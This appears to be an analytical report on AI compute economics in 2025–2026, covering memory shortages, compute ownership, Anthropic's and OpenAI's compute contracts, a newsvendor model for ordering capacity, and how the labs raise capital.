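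That is the main reason why memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out the cost of memory, logic, packaging and other parts for each chip from the four designers, then multiplied by the number of chips produced. Total spending on components went from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Logic stayed at around 13% or 14%. If every price turned out at the unfavorable end of its range, memory's share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%, so it was the largest cost in any case. (These are shares of what the parts cost the designer. The price of a finished accelerator also includes the designer's profit, which is large at Nvidia.)

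Epoch AI also links the shortage to the end of HBM sales to China after new American export controls. That explains why the four US designers' share of HBM rose so sharply in early 2025, but it should also have left more memory for other buyers. American demand used up that extra memory, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were taking nearly the entire supply.

The 63% is probably already out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62 billion on revenue of $78 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). That is a margin of about 80%, so the company is charging far more for its chips than they cost to make.

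### Who owns and uses the world's compute

Epoch AI found that the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, most of it in TPUs. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

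The independent labs own little compute, so their share depends on what they rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The evidence for Anthropic was thinner, consisting of an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The figure for xAI came mostly from its two Memphis sites.

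Together the three had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. The world total is less certain, because chip makers had sold about 20 million by then but nobody knows how many were running. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running, and if it takes six, 12 million were. Much of the 20% to 30% range comes from that uncertainty.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published more careful estimates for five labs at the end of 2025.

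| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to 3.55 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million, so the earlier estimate still holds. In May, Epoch AI also thought that all five labs together probably had less than half of the world's compute. The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million total but just over half of the 12 million total.

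Only forecasts are available for 2026. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to finish the year with more than 5 gigawatts, up from about 2, and says that together they are taking about 30% of the 30 gigawatts the world is adding. If each lab grew from 2 gigawatts to 5, the two would take only a fifth of the new capacity, so either they end the year well above 5 or the 30% is too high. Patel counts the machines Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models, which Epoch AI leaves out of its lab totals.

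Epoch AI and Patel both expect the two labs' share of the world's compute to keep growing. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, the labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Patel thinks they will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, partly because the newest chips do three to five times more work per watt. But he doubts that they could buy 70% or 80% of that year's new capacity at close to current rents. They might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, which would be hard to afford if regulation kept their best models off the market.

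### The tightest bottleneck in late 2026

Memory looks like the tightest constraint on chips due in 2027, followed closely by chip fabrication. SK Hynix's chief executive said in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the memory shortage (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). By October the company had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and it thought the shortage could last through 2030. New SK Hynix plants are unlikely to bring relief before late 2027, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

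Memory makers benefit when buyers expect a long shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Their profits are better evidence of a shortage, because suppliers can charge most where capacity is scarcest. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80%, compared with 58.7% at TSMC in the same quarter. The comparison is imperfect because, as Patel points out, TSMC raises prices slowly even when it could charge more.

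Similarly, TSMC said in October 2026 that demand for its chips exceeded supply, even after it had checked its customers' finances, data center construction and access to power, and that 2027 would be tighter still. It had sent a team to the United States to inspect sites, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). Until recently, AI companies could get more logic chips by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, because the four accelerator designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. That gets harder as AI's share grows. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

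This gives TSMC a lot of power over its customers. Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) have noticed TSMC asserting that power more openly. Even in talks about Terafab, Musk's planned chip plant, TSMC insists on running any factory it shares with Musk.

Later in the decade, the main constraint may shift to suppliers of chipmaking equipment. In March 2026 Patel predicted that it would be ASML by 2030. By August he reported that Zeiss was planning enough mirrors for about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. That was more than Zeiss had thought necessary a few months before, but Patel still thought it was too few.

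The evidence that power and construction are the bottleneck is more local. SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that slow data center construction would hold back AI spending. Patel said in March that scaling up American power would not be a problem, but by August he was worried about politics, citing a ban on data centers in New York and moratoriums in Texas. In a Stanford teaching calculator, energy is the weakest link, with supply growing 15% a year against 45% for chips. But its makers call it a toy, and 45% is far below You's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth in chip computing power. The calculator also compares only growth rates and leaves out how much spare capacity each link started with.

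Others think money is running short before chips or power. The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three cloud companies that have to borrow heavily to build. Epoch AI disagrees, at least for the near term, because lenders agreed to much of the debt for Anthropic's buildout before the company's revenue started growing rapidly. But Google and Broadcom guaranteed most of that debt. A smaller cloud company without such a guarantor could struggle to raise money even when Anthropic can raise it easily.

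Too little money may also be going to the parts of the supply chain where it would help most. Dylan Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), estimated that spending about $6 billion on chip factories adds enough capacity to supply one more gigawatt of accelerators every year. Each of those gigawatts then costs around $38 billion to turn into a data center. A lab or hyperscaler would therefore seem to have good reason to pay for more factories, and he asked why nobody gives Zeiss the money to make more mirrors. Dylan Patel replied that the world is short of capital, and that suppliers so far from the customer are slow to learn about demand. Memory makers are also wary of expanding because prices fell the last time they built too much. So part of today's physical shortage comes from investment decisions that cautious suppliers made two or three years ago.

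### Using several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia and is developing its own chip. In a shortage, the main benefit of using several kinds of chips is access to more supply, because each designer has its own allocation of TSMC's wafers and of HBM. A lab that can use only one kind has to wait for that designer's share. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and also rented Colossus 1, a data center that SpaceX had already filled with Nvidia chips. A lab that could run its models only on TPUs could not have used Colossus 1 at short notice.

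This protection is limited because TSMC makes all of these chips, and their memory comes from the same three companies. A second or third chip type doesn't help a lab if HBM runs out everywhere or an earthquake stops production in Taiwan.

Buying from several chip suppliers also helps Anthropic negotiate, because Amazon and Google know it can place its next order elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell how much money this saves.

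In return, the lab has to make its software work on each chip. Engineers write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations, to suit the memory and wiring of a particular accelerator, and a kernel for an Nvidia GPU won't run on a TPU. Rewriting the kernels may not be enough, because a model's design can also favor one chip. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models consist of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. DeepSeek shaped these experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and they run poorly on TPUs. He adds that OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their parameters at a time than Anthropic's, which pulls the two companies toward different hardware.

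A lab that wants to switch freely between chips may have to give up some of the efficiency of designing for one. Patel thinks the gains from fitting the model, the kernels and the chip to one another can compound to a hundredfold. That would take about seven doublings, so a hundredfold gain is closer to a best case than to what a lab loses by supporting a second chip.

The engineering cost depends mostly on the number of chip types, while the savings grow with the size of the compute bill. Suppose that supporting another chip takes 200 engineers who cost $1 million a year each, or $200 million in total. That is half a percent of Anthropic's annualized compute spending of close to $40 billion, so a 1% price cut would more than cover it. For a lab that spends $200 million a year on compute, the same team would double its costs. Anthropic can also move work between its chips as needs change.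 Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes scheduling jobs across the different types, according to Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve the ‘Buy Too Much or Too Little’ …*. Spare capacity on one type can therefore relieve a shortage on another, if engineers have already ported the work.

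## How labs contract for compute before they know demand

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic must reserve compute years in advance, without knowing how much revenue that compute will bring in. By November 2026, the company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with payments running until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

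How dangerous this is depends on the contract terms. Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity even if it goes unused. It can give up other capacity on three months' notice, and it will owe part of the total only if a supplier secures a building or a loan. Anthropic's S-1 and its amendments set out many of these terms, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

### The contracts in Anthropic's S-1

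Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, meaning the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The Google and Amazon deals include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of computing from Google when that agreement ended, it would owe most or all of the remaining $21.3 billion, depending on certain adjustments.

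Anthropic can't leave these contracts just because demand falls. It can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. This could matter because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Spread evenly over their terms, the three contracts' minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

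Anthropic also leases equipment, mainly through Broadcom. A draft of the prospectus put these leases at about $161.2 billion, and neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Cloud companies supply a working service, but when Anthropic leases chips it also has to arrange the building and power, usually through other partners. It calls this approach Anthropic Direct and expects it to supply a growing share of its compute, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

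Through Anthropic Direct, the company secures sites and power early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Servers make up about 60% of a data center's annual cost, so Anthropic can start the slow work while postponing most of the spending. The plan depends on getting chips later, which is doubtful while memory and TSMC's manufacturing capacity are sold out.

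The agreements with SpaceX are much less binding. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month from October 2026, it would have paid about $25 billion by the end of May, a fifth of the maximum.

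Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and whether certain conditions are met. It leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

| Agreement | Amount | Runs until | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Serious breach by Google that it fails to fix |
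| Amazon cloud | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon that it fails to fix |
| Microsoft cloud | At least $44.9 billion | May or June 2033 (reports differ) | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or non-delivery of a block of capacity |
| Broadcom equipment leases | About $161.2 billion (September draft) | Five-year lease, according to Forlini | Default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
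| Further TPU capacity | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Cost varies with delivery, price and conditions |

Contracts with smaller suppliers can also fail because the supplier can't secure financing or a site. Anthropic has deals with AMD and with two companies that rent out Nvidia chips, Lambda and the British company Nscale. Nscale only has to make its best efforts to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site. Across all suppliers, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on such conditions or carry termination rights, but only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. Anthropic is therefore fairly sure what it must pay over the next year but much less sure how much capacity it will have in 2028.

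### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $517 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because the reports count different things and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June. The Google minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the S-1 and its first amendment, as Rijo noted.

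The lowest figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which added up announced deals. According to Parekh, the total includes more than $300 billion for Amazon and Google, $80 billion for Lambda and Nscale, $50 billion for data centers with the developer Fluidstack, up to $45 billion for SpaceX and $30 billion for Microsoft. Reuters' $518 billion is close only by coincidence, because it comes from the draft prospectus and includes Broadcom's leases instead of the Fluidstack data centers.

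Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including $389.9 billion from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Adding chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion. Forlini's range is narrower, and its main component is $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last up to 20 years. That figure looks like an earlier version of the $451.2 billion that the November filing lists for leases Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started. If so, her total leaves out cloud contracts that accountants don't treat as leases.

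| Total | Published | What it covers | Part that Anthropic owes regardless of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | September, The Information | Announced deals | Not separated |
| $518 billion | September, KSL | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD | About $414 billion |
| $542–567 billion | October, Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026–27, plus later TPU purchases | Not separated |
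| Up to $750 billion | October, Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Not separated |
| $671.5 billion | November, AIStockWire | Signed compute contracts at their maximum value, without data center leases | $441.7 billion |
| $900.9 billion | November, EconoTimes | All purchases and leases in the amended S-1 | At most about $680 billion |

The last column matters most for judging the risk. Anthropic's firm obligation is somewhere between $441.7 billion and roughly $680 billion. The lower figure, from AIStockWire, consists of the three cloud minimums ($276.2 billion) and another $165.5 billion, which is close to the total for the Broadcom leases in the draft. It is probably too low because it omits leases on buildings. The higher figure is the $895.4 billion in the first amendment minus the $213.8 billion of conditional and terminable deals. It may be too high because it may still include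 SpaceX capacity that Anthropic can give up.

Early press figures can also measure something other than the minimum commitment. In the spring, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google over five years. The S-1 gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over just over seven years. The larger figure may have included TPU purchases that Anthropic lists separately, but Zinner could not tell whether the two figures covered the same agreements.

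### OpenAI's forecasts and its contracts

The press most often compares Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's $750 billion through 2030. The OpenAI figure is a spending forecast, as the headline of Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, shows, and not all of it is necessarily under contract.

OpenAI's compute forecasts have changed a lot. In November 2025, Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company told investors to expect around $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as more moderate. The forecast then rose to $665 billion and, in July, to $750 billion. A presentation OpenAI prepared that same month for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

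These figures cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as annual averages. Altman's $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year. The February target averages $120 billion if it covers the five years from 2026, and the July presentation implies $171 billion. OpenAI seems to have cut its plans by about a third and then restored nearly all of the cut within five months. Stan cautions that "infrastructure" may include things that the February target left out, in which case the increase was smaller.

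Separately, the funding behind the plan shrank. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon, and $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras. The Amazon agreement lasts eight years, and Microsoft's has no published schedule, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*, a Chinese business report. Some of the money will probably fall due after 2030, so the total can't be compared directly with OpenAI's $750 billion forecast.

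The tally covers only those five suppliers, so it leaves out OpenAI's agreement for up to 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio. The first 800 megawatts there should start running by 2028. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that Nvidia is backing the first phase with as much as $105 billion.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of these commitments OpenAI could cancel. It may have more freedom to cancel than Anthropic, or just as little. Suppliers have disclosed that OpenAI can cancel part of its CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts, but they haven't published cancellation terms for the other $688 billion.

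### How much capacity to order

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 and earns $2 when customers use it. The lab misses $1 of profit if it orders one unit too few, and loses the $1 it paid if it orders one too many.

The lab should keep adding units as long as the expected gain from the next one exceeds the expected loss. Let p be the probability that demand will be too low to use the next unit. The unit then has a 1 − p chance of earning a profit and a p chance of standing idle, so the lab should stop when

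(1 − p) × cost of a missed sale = p × cost of an idle unit.

Rearranging gives

p = cost of a missed sale ÷ (cost of a missed sale + cost of an idle unit).

If both costs equal 1, p is 50%, so the lab should order enough compute for its median forecast, the level that demand is equally likely to be above or below.

Labs can use unsold chips for research, though, because their researchers always want more. If an unsold unit is worth 0.5 in research, the lab loses only 0.5 on it. Then p is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, and the lab should order enough to meet demand in two out of three cases. A lab that expects its experiments to produce a better model has good reason to order more than a cloud company with the same forecast.

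A higher price for the lab's product also raises the amount of compute it should order. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue. If a unit costs 1 and earns 5, and idle units are worth nothing, a missed sale costs 4 and p rises to 80%. This overstates the case for ordering more, since Anthropic must also pay for research and staff from that revenue.

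Amodei has described a far more cautious policy, in which Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts so that it could still meet its obligations if demand disappointed. If he meant that Anthropic orders only what it could sell in that scenario, p would be 10%, and an idle unit would have to cost nine times as much as a missed sale. This is impossible in the simple model, where an idle unit never costs more than its price.

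The model's main omission is bankruptcy. In the model, a loss of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, but a lab that can't pay its suppliers may lose its models, staff and future profits as well as the money it spent on idle chips. To see how much this matters, suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 12 units, and the lab has no savings and no other costs.

| Ordering rule | Units ordered | Chance that revenue won't cover the bill |
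|---|---|---|
| Idle chips are worth nothing | 7 | 15% |
| Idle chips are worth 0.5 in research | 8.7 | 23% |
| Lab stays solvent at the 10th percentile of demand | 6 | 10% |

At the 10th percentile of demand in this example, the lab would sell 3 units and take in revenue of 6, enough to pay for 6 units of capacity. It can therefore order twice as much capacity as it would sell in that case. This reading is probably closer to what Amodei meant, and it makes Anthropic's policy look much less timid.

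In the example, the research value of idle chips makes a larger order worthwhile, but the larger order raises the risk of bankruptcy from 15% to 23%, because experiments bring in no cash to pay for the chips. Only a lab with savings, or with investors who will pay for the research, can safely act on the 67% answer. Anthropic had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised $81.3 billion in November. Together, these would cover its commitments for the following year three times over, so it can now use a less cautious rule than in 2025.

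The option of renting at short notice has the opposite effect. If a lab can cover a shortage with capacity that costs 1.5 per unit, it still earns a profit of 0.5 on each sale, so ordering too little costs it only 0.5 per unit. If idle chips are worth nothing, p falls to 33%. But the option only helps if someone has spare chips when the lab needs them, which is less likely in a boom, when every lab needs them at once.

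Other omissions are harder to quantify. The most important is that the probabilities are guesses. A customer who reaches a usage limit may also switch to a competitor for good, so a missed sale can lose the lab more than one payment. Capacity may arrive late, and a lab with too much of it can cut prices to fill it. Labs also sign new contracts every few months as their forecasts change, rather than ordering all their capacity at once.

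### What ordering too little cost Anthropic

In late 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh. The Information reported that the company then "scrambled" to find capacity because of unexpected demand for Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, which does similar work for office staff.

A lab that runs short of compute can limit how much each customer uses, accept slowdowns and outages at busy times, or take chips away from its own researchers. It can also pay a premium for whatever capacity is available that month, as Anthropic did.

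In one striking example, Anthropic rented compute from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would take all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because it had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

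*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and showed that their arrangement grew quickly. In June, SpaceX described a deal for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either side could give 90 days' notice to end it. By October, the terms had changed. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was running, which it expected in December, and neither side could give notice before January 2027. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

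The June terms work out to a little over $5 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 for an H100 when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5. Some of SpaceX's chips may be newer and faster than the H100, so the premium may be smaller than this comparison suggests. But Anthropic also seems to be paying a premium in its contracts with Lambda and Nscale, which cost at least $80 billion over six years for at least 460 megawatts. If it gets only 460 megawatts, it is paying about $29 million per megawatt a year, around twice the top of the range that Dylan Patel considers normal.

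Anthropic may well have bought nearly all of its $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter from SpaceX. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion that quarter from a customer it didn't name, which press reports identified as Anthropic. Mainly because of this compute, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell by four points, or about $700 million on $17 billion of revenue. Price cuts also reduced the margin, so this figure is only a rough guide to what the shortage cost that quarter.

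Anthropic was still right to buy the capacity. In the ordering problem, a unit that earns 2 is worth renting at any price below 2, and the company remained profitable on its adjusted measure.

Lost sales are harder to measure because they never appear in the accounts. Amodei had warned in December that a capacity shortfall could send customers to competitors, and some surely left. The shortage slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reverse it. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending nine times as much.

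The remedy has exposed Anthropic to another risk. SpaceX can give notice as early as January 2027, while nearly all the payments on Anthropic's conditional contracts fall after September. If SpaceX wanted its GPUs back, Anthropic might have to replace them at short notice, in what SK Hynix expects to be the worst year of the memory shortage. SpaceX shows no sign of wanting them back. In late November Musk said Anthropic might seek another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

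### Who would pay for ordering too much

Anthropic's obligations rise steeply after the first year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. The rest averages $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company could easily meet these obligations if it kept growing at anywhere near its recent pace. If revenue stopped growing in 2027, its savings would last a few years at most, unless it could cancel enough of the conditional deals.

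Anthropic would probably drop SpaceX first. Cape Fear Advisors expects this because SpaceX's capacity is expensive and can be ended on short notice, and because Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. SpaceX would then lose a customer that seems to have supplied about a third of its third-quarter revenue. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could "easily" rent the machines to somebody else or use them for its own models.

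That would be true if Anthropic had lost business to OpenAI or Google, since the winner would need more compute, but much less so if demand for AI fell everywhere. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in future orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had reported by the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder. If both labs cut back at once, rental prices for compute would fall just as the cloud companies were looking for new customers. TPUs would be especially hard to rent out because fewer customers have software that runs on them.

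Google, Amazon and Microsoft could absorb much of this, because they have other profits and could use the chips themselves. Oracle is more exposed. Its contract with OpenAI makes up nearly half of its $638 billion order book, and it is spending far more on construction than its business brings in. It plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares. CoreWeave's cash outflow was $5.7 billion in the second quarter. Companies like these borrow against their contracts with the labs, so a lab that failed to pay could leave their lenders with half-empty buildings and aging servers.

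A take-or-pay clause legally entitles the supplier to payment, but as Zinner points out, it can't ensure that Anthropic will have the money. A supplier that insisted on full payment might push Anthropic into bankruptcy and recover less than it would by accepting lower payments over a longer period. Google and Amazon, which own shares in Anthropic, would have even more reason to compromise. The smaller cloud companies would find it harder to compromise because their own lenders would still expect payment on time.

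## Where the capital comes from and what investors ask in return

The terms attached to a lab's capital depend heavily on who provides it. A venture fund buys shares in a lab because it hopes to sell them for more. A chip company that buys shares also wants the lab to order its chips. Lenders want interest and collateral, and a parent company wants models for its own products. In 2026, many of those providing capital were also suppliers to the labs they funded.

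### Private investors and the price of a share

A lab that sells new shares never has to pay the money back. Private investors usually receive preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones if the company closes or someone buys it, and they make a profit only if they can sell later. The existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company:

part sold = money raised ÷ value of the company after the sale

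The table applies this to Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the first three rounds.

| Date | Raised by Anthropic | Value afterwards | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
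| November 2026 (listing and private sale) | $117.6 billion | $1.11 trillion | 10.6% |

Anthropic sold only a slightly larger share of itself to raise $65 billion in May 2026 than it did to raise $3.5 billion fourteen months earlier. If investors had still valued the company at $61.5 billion, raising $65 billion would have meant selling just over half of it. Because a higher valuation lets a lab raise the same amount by selling a smaller share, a lab that spends more than it earns has to worry as much about its valuation in the next funding round as about its next model.

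OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, investors sent it another $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that values the company at $1.25 trillion and could bring in up to $9 billion more. The full $20 billion would be about a sixth of what OpenAI raised in March and would cover slightly less than two quarters of adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

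### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, but its shareholders can't invest in the AI division alone. They also own the rocket and satellite businesses, whose profits can support the AI division.

Anthropic's public offering in November raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, including $91.6 billion for the company itself and the rest for existing shareholders who sold (Anthropic, 2026). In a separate sale, seven chip and cloud companies paid another $26 billion for shares at the same price. The $81.3 billion reported in headlines left out this separate sale and the extra shares that the banks running the offering had an option to buy. After fees, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two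 sales, 1.7 times the commitments that fall due by September 2027.

Headlines put Anthropic's value at anything from $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and both figures are defensible, depending on which shares are counted. Cape Fear Advisors counted 13.2 billion shares outstanding before the banks used their option. Those shares are worth $1.10 trillion at the offer price. Adding every share that Anthropic has promised to employees, Amazon and others brings the count to 18.1 billion and the value to $1.51 trillion.

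Public investors get regular audited accounts and can sell on any trading day. A listing also lets early backers sell their shares, including the institutions that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), put more than $90 billion into Anthropic between January and the start of June. Shareholders have little say in running the company, and the seven suppliers' shares carry no ordinary votes.

### Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers

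Supplier financing is investment or credit that a lab receives from a company that also sells it chips or computing services. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic had to publish its main agreements of this kind alongside its S-1, with the prices, revenue targets and capacity thresholds blacked out. The table shows the position of four of the suppliers after the listing.

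| Supplier | Shares bought in 2026 | Further financing on offer | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20 billion | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets, and conditions in compute agreements with third parties |
| Amazon | $5 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
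| Broadcom | $1 billion | $42 billion in total, as notes | Rent due on equipment leased from Broadcom |

Google's targets are based on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them, and if it missed one, Google could postpone the payment, as Zinner explains. Anthropic can therefore get the money most easily when it is selling well and needs it least. Lenders often set conditions like these. The targets give Google some protection against paying for chips that nobody uses.

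Amazon's milestones concern computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. A fall in sales would not directly stop these payments, but moving work to another cloud might. Amazon's arrangement ties investment to purchases more closely than the other does.

Some of the money Anthropic raised in November had already been promised. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that Google's $10 billion purchase counted toward the $20 billion it had previously agreed to provide, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier promise of $5 billion. Anthropic gained $12.5 billion in unconditional cash but lost the same amount of future financing. Nvidia's $10 billion may also overlap with its November 2025 promise to invest up to $10 billion. But Nvidia had already invested some of that in the February round, so at least part of its purchase is probably new money.

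The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%. Each investor can waive its own cap, which suggests that the caps are mainly for the investors' benefit, perhaps to avoid the regulatory or accounting consequences of a larger stake. Amazon's cap now matters because its early investment did so well. Amazon paid $6.2 billion for its remaining convertible notes, which convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. At the offer price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times what it paid.

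Amazon chose not to waive the cap, so only 293 million of those shares converted at the listing. The rest will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, or Anthropic will repay the principal at maturity. Amazon can choose to deduct this repayment from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares outstanding, which is above the 12% cap, so the cap presumably also counts shares Anthropic has yet to issue.

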